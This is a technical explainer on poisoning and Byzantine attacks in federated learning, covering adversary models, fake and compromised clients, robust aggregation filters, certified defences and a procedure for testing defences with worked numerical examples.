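The shift of 0.025 in the 20-client example required the adversary to know which two clients had the highest means. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two adversaries, only one of which can use such knowledge to choose its clients. A *fixed-set adversary* controls a set of clients that does not depend on the data. A *flexible-set adversary* inspects every client's data before deciding which clients to corrupt. Both can read all the data before choosing their false values.

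If the two clients are fixed in advance, the adversary removes two typical clients instead of the two highest, and the median of client means moves by about 0.014 instead of 0.025. A flexible-set adversary lowers the median by about 0.013 by deleting the two highest clients, and by about as much again by adding two low ones. A fixed-set adversary gains only from adding low clients, because the clients it removes are a random selection.

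Konstantinov and colleagues study the general problem of learning a classifier or another predictor when all honest clients draw from the same distribution. Let ε be the share of corrupted clients, *g* the number of untouched ones and *m* the number of points in each. In many common settings, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds on the error beyond that of the best available predictor are:

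| Adversary | Bound on the extra error | With 2 of 20 clients corrupted and *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set | 1/√(*gm*) + ε/√*m* | 0.034 |
| Flexible-set | 1/√(*gm*) + ε^(1/4)/√*m* | 0.080 |
| None, but one client learns alone | 1/√*m* | 0.100 |

An honest client therefore gains from joining the others even if some are malicious. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the fourth root comes from their proof technique and not from the adversary's real power. The 20-client example is consistent with this, since both shifts are roughly proportional to ε when ε is small and differ by a factor of about two. However, the example only involves estimating one mean.

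Both bounds approach zero as *m* grows, provided that fewer than half of the clients are corrupted. The learner that achieves them uses a client's data only if they resemble the data of at least half of the other clients. Honest clients pass this test because large samples from the same distribution look alike. A corrupted client that passes must have data similar to those of at least one honest client, so it can do little harm.

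A server that merges the data loses this protection. For any method that trains on the pooled points, there is some problem with a perfect solution where a fixed-set adversary causes an error above ε/(8(1 − ε)) with probability greater than 1/20. For ε = 10 percent, this bound is about 1.4 percent, and larger samples do not lower it. The adversary is the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from knowing which points arrived together.

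Learners that do use the client structure also face a limit. In some problems with a perfect solution, their error exceeds ε/(8*m*) with probability greater than 1/20, regardless of the number of clients. With ε = 10 percent, this limit is only about 0.01 percent when *m* = 100, but it rises to 1.25 percent when each phone contributes a single point (*m* = 1).

### Fake and compromised clients

An attacker can create fake clients or compromise existing ones. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) point out in *Fake or Compromised?* that researchers studying attacks on federated learning usually assume one or the other. In these studies, fake clients typically make up more than 10 percent of all clients, while compromised clients make up less than 1 percent.

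The difference reflects how much harder it is to compromise a real client than to create a fake one. One computer can simulate many Android phones, each of which joins the system as a separate client. To compromise a real phone, an attacker has to get past its security software or trick its owner. Mozaffari and colleagues consider large numbers of fake clients unrealistic for well-protected systems such as Gboard or Siri but plausible for applications built on less secure platforms.

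Adding fake clients is the client-level form of injection, and taking over existing ones allows a combined attack. The client-level form of removal is to keep genuine clients from taking part, for example by blocking their connections. With 20 honest clients, these attacks move the median of client means as follows:

| Attack on two clients | Shift in the median |
|---|---|
| Block the two clients with the highest means | 0.013 |
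| Add two fake clients with very low means | 0.013 |
| Compromise two clients chosen in advance | 0.014 |
| Compromise the two clients with the highest means | 0.025 |

A fake client does almost as much harm here as a compromised client chosen in advance. An attacker who can create ten fake clients for every one they could compromise could therefore do far more damage with fake clients.

Compromised clients hold genuine data, but a fake client starts with none, so its operator knows only what the server sends out. In one attack that needs only this information, the operator picks a useless, randomly initialised model and sends updates in every round to move the shared model towards it. An attacker with genuine data can instead estimate what honest updates look like and make false ones that differ enough to do harm but not enough to be rejected.

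Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attack that uses both compromised and fake clients. The attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to produce credible updates for many fake clients. The fake clients cannot delete anyone else's data, so this remains mostly an injection attack, but the injected updates reflect the real data distribution. In their experiments, both kinds of malicious client send updates chosen by the attacker, which don't have to come from honest training on any dataset.

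### From false data to arbitrary messages

A corrupted client may be able to change only its data, or it may be able to change its messages as well. Pillutla and colleagues compare five kinds of corruption by the capabilities they require:

| Kind of corruption | Write data | Read the model | Write the model | Interfere with aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental faults | no | no | no | no |
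| Fixed data poisoning | yes | no | no | no |
| Adaptive data poisoning | yes | yes | no | no |
| Update poisoning | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Byzantine | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first three capabilities match the steps described earlier: rewriting the data before training, rewriting it every round after reading the current model, and replacing the training program. *Interfering with aggregation* means breaking the protocol that combines the updates.

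The last capability matters when the server uses secure aggregation and sees only averages. A client that violates the cryptographic protocol can corrupt the average itself, and Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built on such averages can withstand this. Most other authors, including those below, call a client Byzantine if it can send arbitrary updates, which corresponds to the table's "update poisoning".

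In the 20-client example, the adversary gains nothing from being able to send any message. Two clients that report −1,000 move the median no further than two clients whose false data have a mean of −1. Three papers compare the two kinds of attack in more general settings, and their results appear to conflict.

### Turning a false message into false data

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only choose their data can achieve the same result as one who can send any gradient. The proof applies to personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a local model, all users share a global model, and a penalty keeps the local models close to the global one.

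For example, suppose each model is a single number and the global model is the average of the local ones. Three honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and an attacker wants the global model to settle at 1. At that value, each honest user pulls the global model down with a strength of 1, so the attacker's messages must pull it up with a strength of 3. A local model of 4 produces that pull, since 4 − 1 = 3. The attacker can therefore fill its dataset with enough points equal to 4 that its local model settles close to 4, and then run the training program honestly. The global model ends up near (0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.

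The general proof follows the same two steps. It first finds the local model that would justify the attacker's final gradient, and then builds a dataset that teaches this model. The theorem requires the following conditions:

- Any user who supplies enough data consistent with some model must end up with a local model close to it, whatever the other users do. The paper proves this for standard forms of linear and logistic regression.
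- The loss of each local model must be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.
- The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, must be constant.
- The attacker's gradients must converge, so they settle down to a fixed value.

The attacker must also be free to make up as many points as it needs. If the server in the example discarded all values above 1, the attacker could not train its local model to the value 4.

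The result matters because false data are harder to expose than false messages. A poisoned client can publish its dataset and prove that it ran every computation correctly. The theorem covers only the point where training ends, not an attacker that keeps changing its messages in response to what it observes. In the theorem's setting, the server combines the gradients without a robust rule.

Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2024 paper extended the comparison to servers that use robust rules. When *f* of *N* clients are corrupted, the smallest excess loss that the server can guarantee is of order (*f*/*N*) × ζ²/μ, whether those clients train on false data or send arbitrary messages. The server cannot guarantee a lower order even against false data, because it cannot tell a poisoned client from an honest client with unusual data. A trimmed mean reaches this order even against arbitrary messages.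 Training time is also the same for both kinds of corruption, up to constants, when the loss curves about equally in all directions.

### Why Byzantine clients can still do more harm on new data

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026, first released in 2025), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues found a difference in *generalization error*, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. They measure how much replacing a single honest training point can change the trained model. If this change is always small, the model cannot depend much on chance features of its training data, so the generalization error is small too.

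Their server uses a rule that averages the *N* − *f* updates that agree best and ignores the rest. For convex losses, corruption adds a term of order *f*/(*N* − *f*) to the sensitivity if the clients can only poison their data. If they can send any message and make up at least a third of all clients, the added term is at least of order √(*f*/(*N* − 2*f*)). For 15 clients, and ignoring constants, the two terms are:

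| Corrupted clients out of 15 | False data | Arbitrary messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

An example with three clients, one of them corrupted, shows how this happens. The server averages the two client gradients that are closest together. Each client has ten points, and the gradient of a single point must lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose the corrupted client can only choose its data. The honest clients send 0 and −1, and the poisoned client sends 0.99. The closest pair is 0 and 0.99, so the server moves by 0.495. If one of the first honest client's ten points changes from 0 to −1, that client sends −0.1. The closest pair is now −0.1 and −1, so the server moves by −0.55. Changing one point has shifted the server's step by 1.045. By the paper's bound, no poisoned dataset can make this shift larger than 1.1.

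A Byzantine client can do more, because it can send values that no dataset could produce and can react to what it observes. If the honest clients send 1 and −1 and the Byzantine client sends 2, the closest pair is 1 and 2, so the server moves by 1.5. If one of the first client's points changes from 1 to 0, that client sends 0.9, and the Byzantine client responds by sending −2. The closest pair is now −1 and −2, so the server moves by −1.5, a shift of 3 caused by changing a single point.

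This doesn't contradict the earlier papers, which measure other things. The 2022 theorem is about which final models an attacker can reach when the server uses no robust rule. The 2024 comparison covers *optimization error*, which depends on how well the server estimates the direction that reduces the honest clients' loss. In the worst case, false data can distort that estimate as much as arbitrary messages can. Generalization error depends on how strongly the result reacts to one training point, so it matters that a poisoned client must fix its dataset before training and that its gradients stay within the limits set by the loss function.

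The 2024 paper also found comparable losses on new data for both attacks, but it assumed that honest clients draw fresh points in every round. Boudou and colleagues assume that each client reuses a fixed dataset, which lets the model adapt to accidental features of that dataset. A hospital with a fixed set of patient records fits their assumption better than the 2024 paper's.

How much the difference matters for a typical system is less certain. The gap is proven only when at least a third of the clients are Byzantine, far more than the two in 20 of the earlier example. Below a third, Boudou and colleagues have only an upper bound for Byzantine clients. In their simulation with 15 clients, a Byzantine attack caused a larger generalization error than the worst data poisoning for every number of corrupted clients from one to seven, but they constructed the data to make the attack effective.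 They leave open whether the gap is more than a constant factor when the share of corrupted clients is small.

Boudou and colleagues suggest using *zero-knowledge proofs* to limit a Byzantine client to data poisoning. With such a proof, a client can show that its update follows from a dataset it committed to before training, without revealing the data.

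## Choosing and testing a defence for each adversary

A defence that searches for false points cannot undo a removal attack, because the attack leaves no false points to find. If the adversary deletes 7 and 8 from the ten-point dataset, a filter can only discard more genuine points. A filter triggered by high variance would not start, since the deletion lowers the variance from 3 to 1.73. Discarding 2 and 3 as well would bring the mean back to 5, but there would be no reason to do that without prior knowledge that the clean values were symmetric and that the missing ones came from the top.

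### Trimming turns injection into removal

The server doesn't know which end of the data an attack will come from, so a trimmed mean drops points from both. Dropping two at each end of the ten-point dataset gives:

| Attack | Points left after trimming | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 |
| Delete 7 and 8 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.5 |
| Add two 0s | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 4.375 |
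| Replace 7 and 8 with two 0s | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3.833 |

After the injection, trimming discards both zeros, but also 7 and 8. This leaves the same eight points as the removal attack, so the trimmed mean is 4.375, the same as the plain mean after removal. After the combined attack, 7 and 8 are already gone, so trimming discards the two 6s instead. The result is the plain mean of the original dataset without its four largest points.

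For any sample of single numbers, if the server trims *k* points from each end, adding *k* false points can shift the result no further than deleting *k* genuine points would shift the plain mean. Replacing *k* points can shift it no further than deleting 2*k* would. How well trimming works therefore depends on how much the clean mean moves when genuine points are deleted.

### Noticing that points are missing

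The server needs information from outside the visible sample to detect a removal attack. The simplest kind is a committed count, which the client sends before an adversary gains access. Suppose the server knows that a client held ten points, and the client reports eight points with a mean of 4.375. The eight points add up to 35. If every value lies between 0 and 10, the two missing points add up to between 0 and 20, so the clean mean lies between 3.5 and 5.5.

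For the other two attacks, someone who can read the points can do a similar calculation by trying every way to undo two changes:

| Attack | Clean means that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Delete 7 and 8 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Add two 0s | 3.5 to 5 |
| Replace 7 and 8 with two 0s | 2.3 to 5.5 |

The combined attack leaves the widest range. It also keeps the count at ten, so the server needs a commitment to the records' contents as well as their count. The client can send in advance a cryptographic hash of its records, a short code that changes if any record changes. The zero-knowledge proofs mentioned earlier could then show that the client trained on exactly those records.

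A check at the source can catch deletions that happen before the client commits. For example, if a laboratory machine numbers its results, a gap in the numbers reveals a missing result. But a gap doesn't prove an attack, because people also delete their own photos and patients withdraw consent.

Other protections, such as an assumption about the tails of the clean data, limit the damage without detecting anything. Diakonikolas and Kane use a family of distributions to show why the server needs such an assumption. In each distribution, only one value has positive probability. That probability is ε, and the value equals the mean. With clean data, a learner can find the mean by waiting until some value appears twice. An adversary with budget ε can delete every copy of that value, which erases all information about the mean.

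Another protection is to widen the uncertainty set, the collection of possible clean datasets that the model must handle. After the removal attack above, a server that answers 4.5, the middle of the range, is wrong by at most 1 whatever the missing values were. But the wider the set, the less accurate the server is when nobody attacks.

A malicious client can defeat each of these protections:

| Protection | What it does | How a malicious client defeats it |
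|---|---|---|
| Committed count | Reveals a change in the number of points | Replaces points, or deletes them before committing |
| Committed contents | Reveals any later change | Commits to data it has already corrupted |
| Numbered records | Reveal gaps | Controls the device that assigns the numbers |
| Assumption about tails | Limits the damage from deletion | Deletes more than the assumed share |
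| Wider uncertainty set | Limits the damage up to a chosen budget | Exceeds the budget, or skips the calculation |

Commitments therefore protect honest clients that someone compromises later. They do little against a client that was malicious from the start.

### Why resilience protects against added points

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) connects the damage from removal to the damage from injection. It calls a group of points resilient around a centre *c* if every large part of the group has a mean close to *c*. Let *D* be the largest possible distance between *c* and the group's mean after deleting up to *k* points. In the ten-point dataset, with *c* = 5 and *k* = 2, *D* is 0.625.

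Now suppose an adversary adds *k* points to a clean sample of *n*. The server doesn't know which points are false. It searches the *n* + *k* visible points for any group of *n* that is resilient around some centre with the same limit *D*. At least one such group exists, because the clean sample itself qualifies. The server may find a different group, *G*, but the centre of *G* must be close to the clean centre:

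1. The clean sample and *G* each leave out *k* of the *n* + *k* visible points, so they share at least *n* − *k* points.
2. The shared points are what remains of the clean sample after deleting at most *k* points. Their mean is therefore within *D* of the clean centre.
3. The shared points are also what remains of *G* after deleting at most *k* points, so their mean is within *D* of the centre of *G*.
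4. The two centres are therefore at most 2*D* apart.

The proof doesn't use the positions of the false points, so it holds even if they are arbitrarily far away. It works for vectors too, with any standard way of measuring length.

When the adversary adds two zeros to the ten-point dataset, the server has 66 groups of ten to check. Only the clean sample is resilient with a limit of 0.625, so the server recovers the mean of 5 exactly. Less conspicuous false points do more harm. If the adversary adds two 2s, the group without 7 and 8 also qualifies, and the server could return its mean of 3.9. That error of 1.1 is close to the guaranteed maximum of 1.25. The plain mean of all twelve points is 4.5, an error of only 0.5, so resilience limits the worst-case error but doesn't improve the estimate in every case.

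A small change extends the proof to the combined adversary. If the adversary replaces *k* of *n* points, *n* − *k* genuine ones remain, and the server searches for a resilient group of that size. This group shares at least *n* − 2*k* points with the clean sample, so the error bound now depends on how far deleting 2*k* points can shift the clean mean. Deleting four of the ten points can shift it by 1.167, so the guaranteed maximum error is 2.33. Under removal alone, the server can use the plain mean, and the maximum error is *D*, or 0.625.

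Steinhardt and colleagues also cover the case in which most points are false. The server can't identify the right answer, because an adversary with half the points can submit a shifted copy of the clean data. It can still list a few candidates, one of which is close to the truth. If a quarter of the points are genuine, it needs at most eight. A small trusted sample could help it choose among them, for example when fake clients outnumber real ones.

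The search is impractical for larger samples. With 10,000 genuine points and 100 false ones, there are about 10²⁴² groups to consider. Fast methods use the variance instead, because a sample whose variance is limited in every direction is also resilient.

### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a filter that repeatedly finds the direction in which the data vary most. For clean data with variance 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

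1. Compute the mean of the visible points and their covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance. This is the matrix's top eigenvector.
3. If that variance is close to 1, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Set the score to zero for all but the share ε of points with the highest scores.
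5. Discard each point with a probability proportional to its score, so that the highest-scoring point always goes. Return to step 1.

In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, the adversary adds 100 false points, all 10 units out in the same direction, to 10,000 genuine ones. The false points raise the variance in that direction to 1.97, whereas in a clean sample of this size the largest variance in any direction would be about 1.21 by chance. Almost no genuine points lie more than 4 units out in that direction, so the filter can discard the false points and lose hardly any genuine ones.

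Here, a false point has a score of about 98 and a typical genuine point has a score of about 1. Without the cut-off in step 4, each genuine point would have roughly a 1 percent chance of being removed, and the filter would discard about 100 genuine points along with the 100 false ones.

The filter doesn't need to find every false point, because false points that together shift the mean also raise the variance. If the largest variance is at most 1 + λ, the error of the mean is at most of order δ + √(ελ), where δ depends on how much deleting any small share of the clean points can change their mean and variance. The guarantee covers combined corruption, but only if those changes are small. For a normal distribution, δ is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), the same order as the shift from cutting off a tail. With ε = 1 percent and λ = 0.2, √(ελ) is about 0.045.

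For single numbers, the filter reduces to a simple rule. The version below discards the point farthest from the mean until the variance is at most 3.1, slightly above the clean value of 3:

| Attack on the ten-point dataset | Result of the filter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 7 and 8 | 4.375 | 4.5 |
| Add two 0s | 5 | 4.375 |
| Replace 7 and 8 with two 0s | 4.375 | 3.833 |
| Add two points at 3.1 | 4.68 | 4.525 |
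| Replace 7 and 8 with two points at 1.2 | 3.74 | 3.833 |

The filter completely undoes the injection of two zeros. After the combined attack with zeros, it discards both zeros, but the damage from the deletions remains. In the last two rows, the attackers know the threshold and keep the variance below it, so the filter discards nothing. Against such a combined attacker, it does slightly worse than the trimmed mean.

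### Small changes to every point

In the models so far, each point is either corrupted or untouched. But a faulty sensor or a subtle attack may shift every point slightly, which a budget of *k* points doesn't cover. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) studies an adversary that may change a share ε of the points arbitrarily and move the others by a small average distance *w*.

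The aim is also to estimate the whole distribution, not just its mean, with a small error in Wasserstein distance, including when only a few directions of the data are examined. Ideally, the method would delete a share ε of the visible points so that the rest are as close as possible to some distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction, with closeness measured by a version of Wasserstein distance that uses squared distances. That calculation is too hard, so the algorithm instead adds up the variance above 1 across all directions and filters points to reduce the total. If the variances in three perpendicular directions are 1.5, 1.3 and 0.8, for example, the total excess is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The ordinary filter would use only the largest variance, 1.5.

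If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, the error over any *j* directions is of order √(ε*j*) + *w*, plus sampling error. Ignoring constants and sampling error, this is 0.15 for one direction and 1.05 for 100 when ε = 1 percent and *w* = 0.05. No method can achieve a better order for large samples. When there are no small shifts (*w* = 0), the ordinary filter is enough.

The algorithm's estimate consists only of points it received, and the term √(ε*j*) accounts for the deleted ones.

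### Filtering whole client updates

In federated learning, the server can apply the same filter to the clients' updates, treating each update as one point. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses this method against an adversary that may add, delete or modify a share ε of the updates. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that deletes some data in every client, because that can alter more than a share ε of the updates.

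Suppose *N* clients hold *m* points each, the model has *d* parameters, and the variance of the gradients is limited in every direction. For strongly convex losses, which rise steeply away from a single minimum, no method can guarantee that the error, the distance between the trained model and the best one, is below order √(ε/*m* + *d*/(*Nm*)). Taking the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately increases the guaranteed error by a factor of about √*d*, or 32 for 1,000 parameters. Filtering removes that factor from the part of the error that corruption causes.

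The experiments used two sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. The basic filter and a close variant performed well under every attack. Each of the simpler rules failed under at least one attack. The trimmed mean, for example, failed under an attack designed against it, and the median failed under a different attack. The attacks consisted of false updates, so the experiments don't measure the effect of deleting training data.

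The full covariance matrix was too large to compute, so Zhu and colleagues split the parameters into blocks of 1,000 and filtered each block separately. This limits the results because an attacker can cause a small error in every block. A model with a million parameters has 1,000 such blocks, and equal errors in all of them combine into an overall error about 32 times as large as the error in one.

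Another version first averages random groups of updates. In theory this improves accuracy, but in the experiments it did worse, probably because one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, about 36 percent of groups of two and 49 percent of groups of three contain at least one. An advantage of grouping is that it works with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the group averages.

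### A filter fast enough for large models

A covariance matrix for a million parameters has a trillion entries, and current models have far more parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called RandEigen, whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of updates times the number of parameters. Its bias, measured in standard deviations of the clean updates, doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

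RandEigen changes the standard filter in two ways. It uses a fast randomised method to approximate the direction of largest variance, and it stops when further filtering no longer changes the result much, instead of using a threshold calculated in advance from clean data. Such a threshold is hard to set in practice because a server rarely knows how much honest updates vary. Removing it also makes attacks like the one with two points at 1.2 harder to plan, because the attacker has no fixed threshold to stay under.

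The threat model assumes the attacker knows the full training procedure and the distribution of clean updates, but not the server's random choices. The proof requires fewer than one in 12 updates to be false, though the filter also worked in experiments with 20 percent. It neutralised ten attacks, including one designed to cause the largest possible bias in filters without randomness. It ran about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter with 1,000 parameters, and over 300 times as fast with more than 8,000. When there was no attack, the filter reduced accuracy by at most 2 percent.

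Lee and colleagues warn that limiting the bias in each step doesn't stop every attack, since an attack might do harm while hardly moving the average update. BadSampler is close to such an attack, because its clients train on genuine images and send updates that resemble honest ones. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it, and a filter for unusual updates may do little against it.

### A wider uncertainty set inside each client

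*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) deals with false points inside the clients' datasets. Its method trains the model to do well on the worst distribution in an uncertainty set around the observed data. Earlier methods of this kind often define the set by Wasserstein distance, which works badly with outliers. If 10 percent of the points are false and lie 1,000 units away, the set needs a radius of about 100 to include the clean distribution. A set that large also includes many unrealistic distributions, which makes the trained model too conservative.

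The new set allows points to be moved or reweighted. The penalty for moving a point grows with the distance it moves. The penalty for reweighting is based on *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which depends on the relative change in weight and not on distance. Reducing the weight of those 10 percent to zero adds a penalty of log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, times a chosen constant, wherever the false points lie. A small set can therefore include the clean distribution.

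The same set can account for removed points. Changing weights alone can't bring back the 7 and 8 in the ten-point dataset, because they have no weight to increase. But moving the remaining points can restore the clean distribution at a Wasserstein distance of 0.625.

The set still contains corrupted distributions, so the server must supply a scoring function that gives high scores to suspicious points, such as medical readings outside the possible range. A point's influence on training falls exponentially as its score rises. The method therefore depends on knowing roughly what false points look like, and false points that look ordinary will get low scores. Wang and colleagues report clear improvements over existing methods on artificial and real data.

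The method assumes that clients are honest even if their data are corrupted. Each client calculates the weights of its own points, so a malicious client can skip this step. In each round, every client also reports a number that is larger when the model does badly on its data, and the server gives clients with larger numbers more influence. The algorithm doesn't check these numbers, so a malicious client could report a huge one and dominate the average.

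### Certificates that count insertions and deletions

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. In the voting defence of Chen and colleagues, the guarantee depends on how far the winning answer leads the runner-up. Suppose each subset consists of *s* random draws, with repetition allowed, from *n* points. Using the corrected value for deletion mentioned earlier, their general condition requires the following lead, as a share of the votes, against ρ changes:

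- deletions: 1 − (1 − ρ/*n*)^*s*
- insertions: (1 + ρ/*n*)^*s* − 1
- modifications: 2 − 2(1 − ρ/*n*)^*s*

The formula for deletions is the probability that a random subset contains at least one deleted point. A modification can affect the vote twice, as in the earlier example with ten classifiers. For 50,000 points, subsets of 1,000 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the certificate covers:

| Permitted change | Largest number of changes covered |
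|---|---|
| Deletion | 34 |
| Insertion | 20 |
| Modification | 14 |
| Any mixture of the three | 14 |

Smaller subsets allow more changes for the same lead, but each classifier then learns from less data, so the lead may shrink. If the server has some data known to be clean, Chen and colleagues show that every classifier can train on all of it, with only the untrusted data sampled at random.

The server must choose the row of the table that fits the attack, because the figures describe changes to the dataset on which it computed the votes. If an attacker has already removed points from that dataset, inserting them again would recover the clean data. To know whether the clean data would have given the same prediction, the server therefore needs the certificate for insertion, which covers 20 points, not 34. After an injection attack, it needs the certificate for deletion.

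In federated learning, a certificate that counts points may not cover even one malicious client. If 100 clients hold 500 points each, one client can change 500 points, far more than the 14 it covers. The same formulas apply to clients if each classifier is trained on the data of five randomly drawn clients. With 100 clients and a lead of 50 percentage points, the certificate then covers five clients with arbitrary data, or eight whose data had already disappeared before the vote. It still guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

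### A test procedure

Tests with a single attack can make a weak defence look strong, as with the combined attack on the filter, where two zeros gave a result of 4.375 and two points at 1.2 gave 3.74. The following procedure covers the differences between adversaries that matter most:

1. **Measure the defence without an attack.** Train with and without it on the same clients, to see how much accuracy it costs.
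2. **Run removal, injection and combined attacks separately.** Match the budgets in two ways. With 2,000 points and a budget of 200, delete 200, add 200 and replace 200. Then also replace only 100, which takes the same number of edits as deleting or adding 200.
3. **Vary where the budget falls.** With 20 clients of 100 points each, put all the corruption in two clients, then spread it over five, ten and all 20. An attack that adds or replaces points should also be run with clients that send arbitrary messages.
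4. **Let the attacker know the defence.** It should tune its false values and its choice of deletions against the rule the server uses, including any threshold. Only the server's random choices should stay secret. A second attacker that can't see the data shows how much of the damage depends on inspecting it.
5. **Report the worst result.** Give the lowest final accuracy over all attacks, with the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy on individual classes and chosen examples needs its own figures, because the deletion attacks of Barash and colleagues changed single predictions while overall accuracy hardly moved.

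Testing each defence with four budgets, four ways of spreading them and five repetitions takes 80 training runs, plus any the attacker needs for tuning. A tester with less computing time can start with mean estimation, where a run takes a fraction of a second, and keep the full training runs for the attacks that did the most damage in those tests.

ByzFL, the software library by González and colleagues, automates part of this work. Its 2025 description covers the steps as follows:

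| Part of the test | Support in ByzFL |
|---|---|
| Different numbers of malicious clients | Yes |
| Honest clients whose data differ | Yes, with an adjustable degree of difference |
| Attacks tuned to the defence | Yes, for two attacks on updates |
| Worst result over several attacks | Yes |
| Combined attack on data | Only as label flipping |
| Removal of training points | Not among the listed attacks |
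| Injection of extra training points | Not among the listed attacks |
| A few corrupted points in every client | Not among the listed settings |

For the tuned attacks, the library tests a range of strengths and uses the one that moves the server's combined update farthest from the average of the honest updates. This finds the most harmful step in the current round, which may not be the most harmful over all of training.

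ByzFL's worst-case calculation can also make a defence look better than it is. For each attack, it records the highest test accuracy the model reached during training, then reports the lowest of these figures. A model that reached 90 percent early and later collapsed to 20 percent would count as 90. A tester should therefore record the final accuracy too.

Testers can add the missing attacks to the existing ByzFL framework, which divides a dataset among the clients before training starts. After the split, they can delete, add or replace points in each client's share and then run the normal training program. An attack that changes its data during training, as BadSampler does, would need a modified client.
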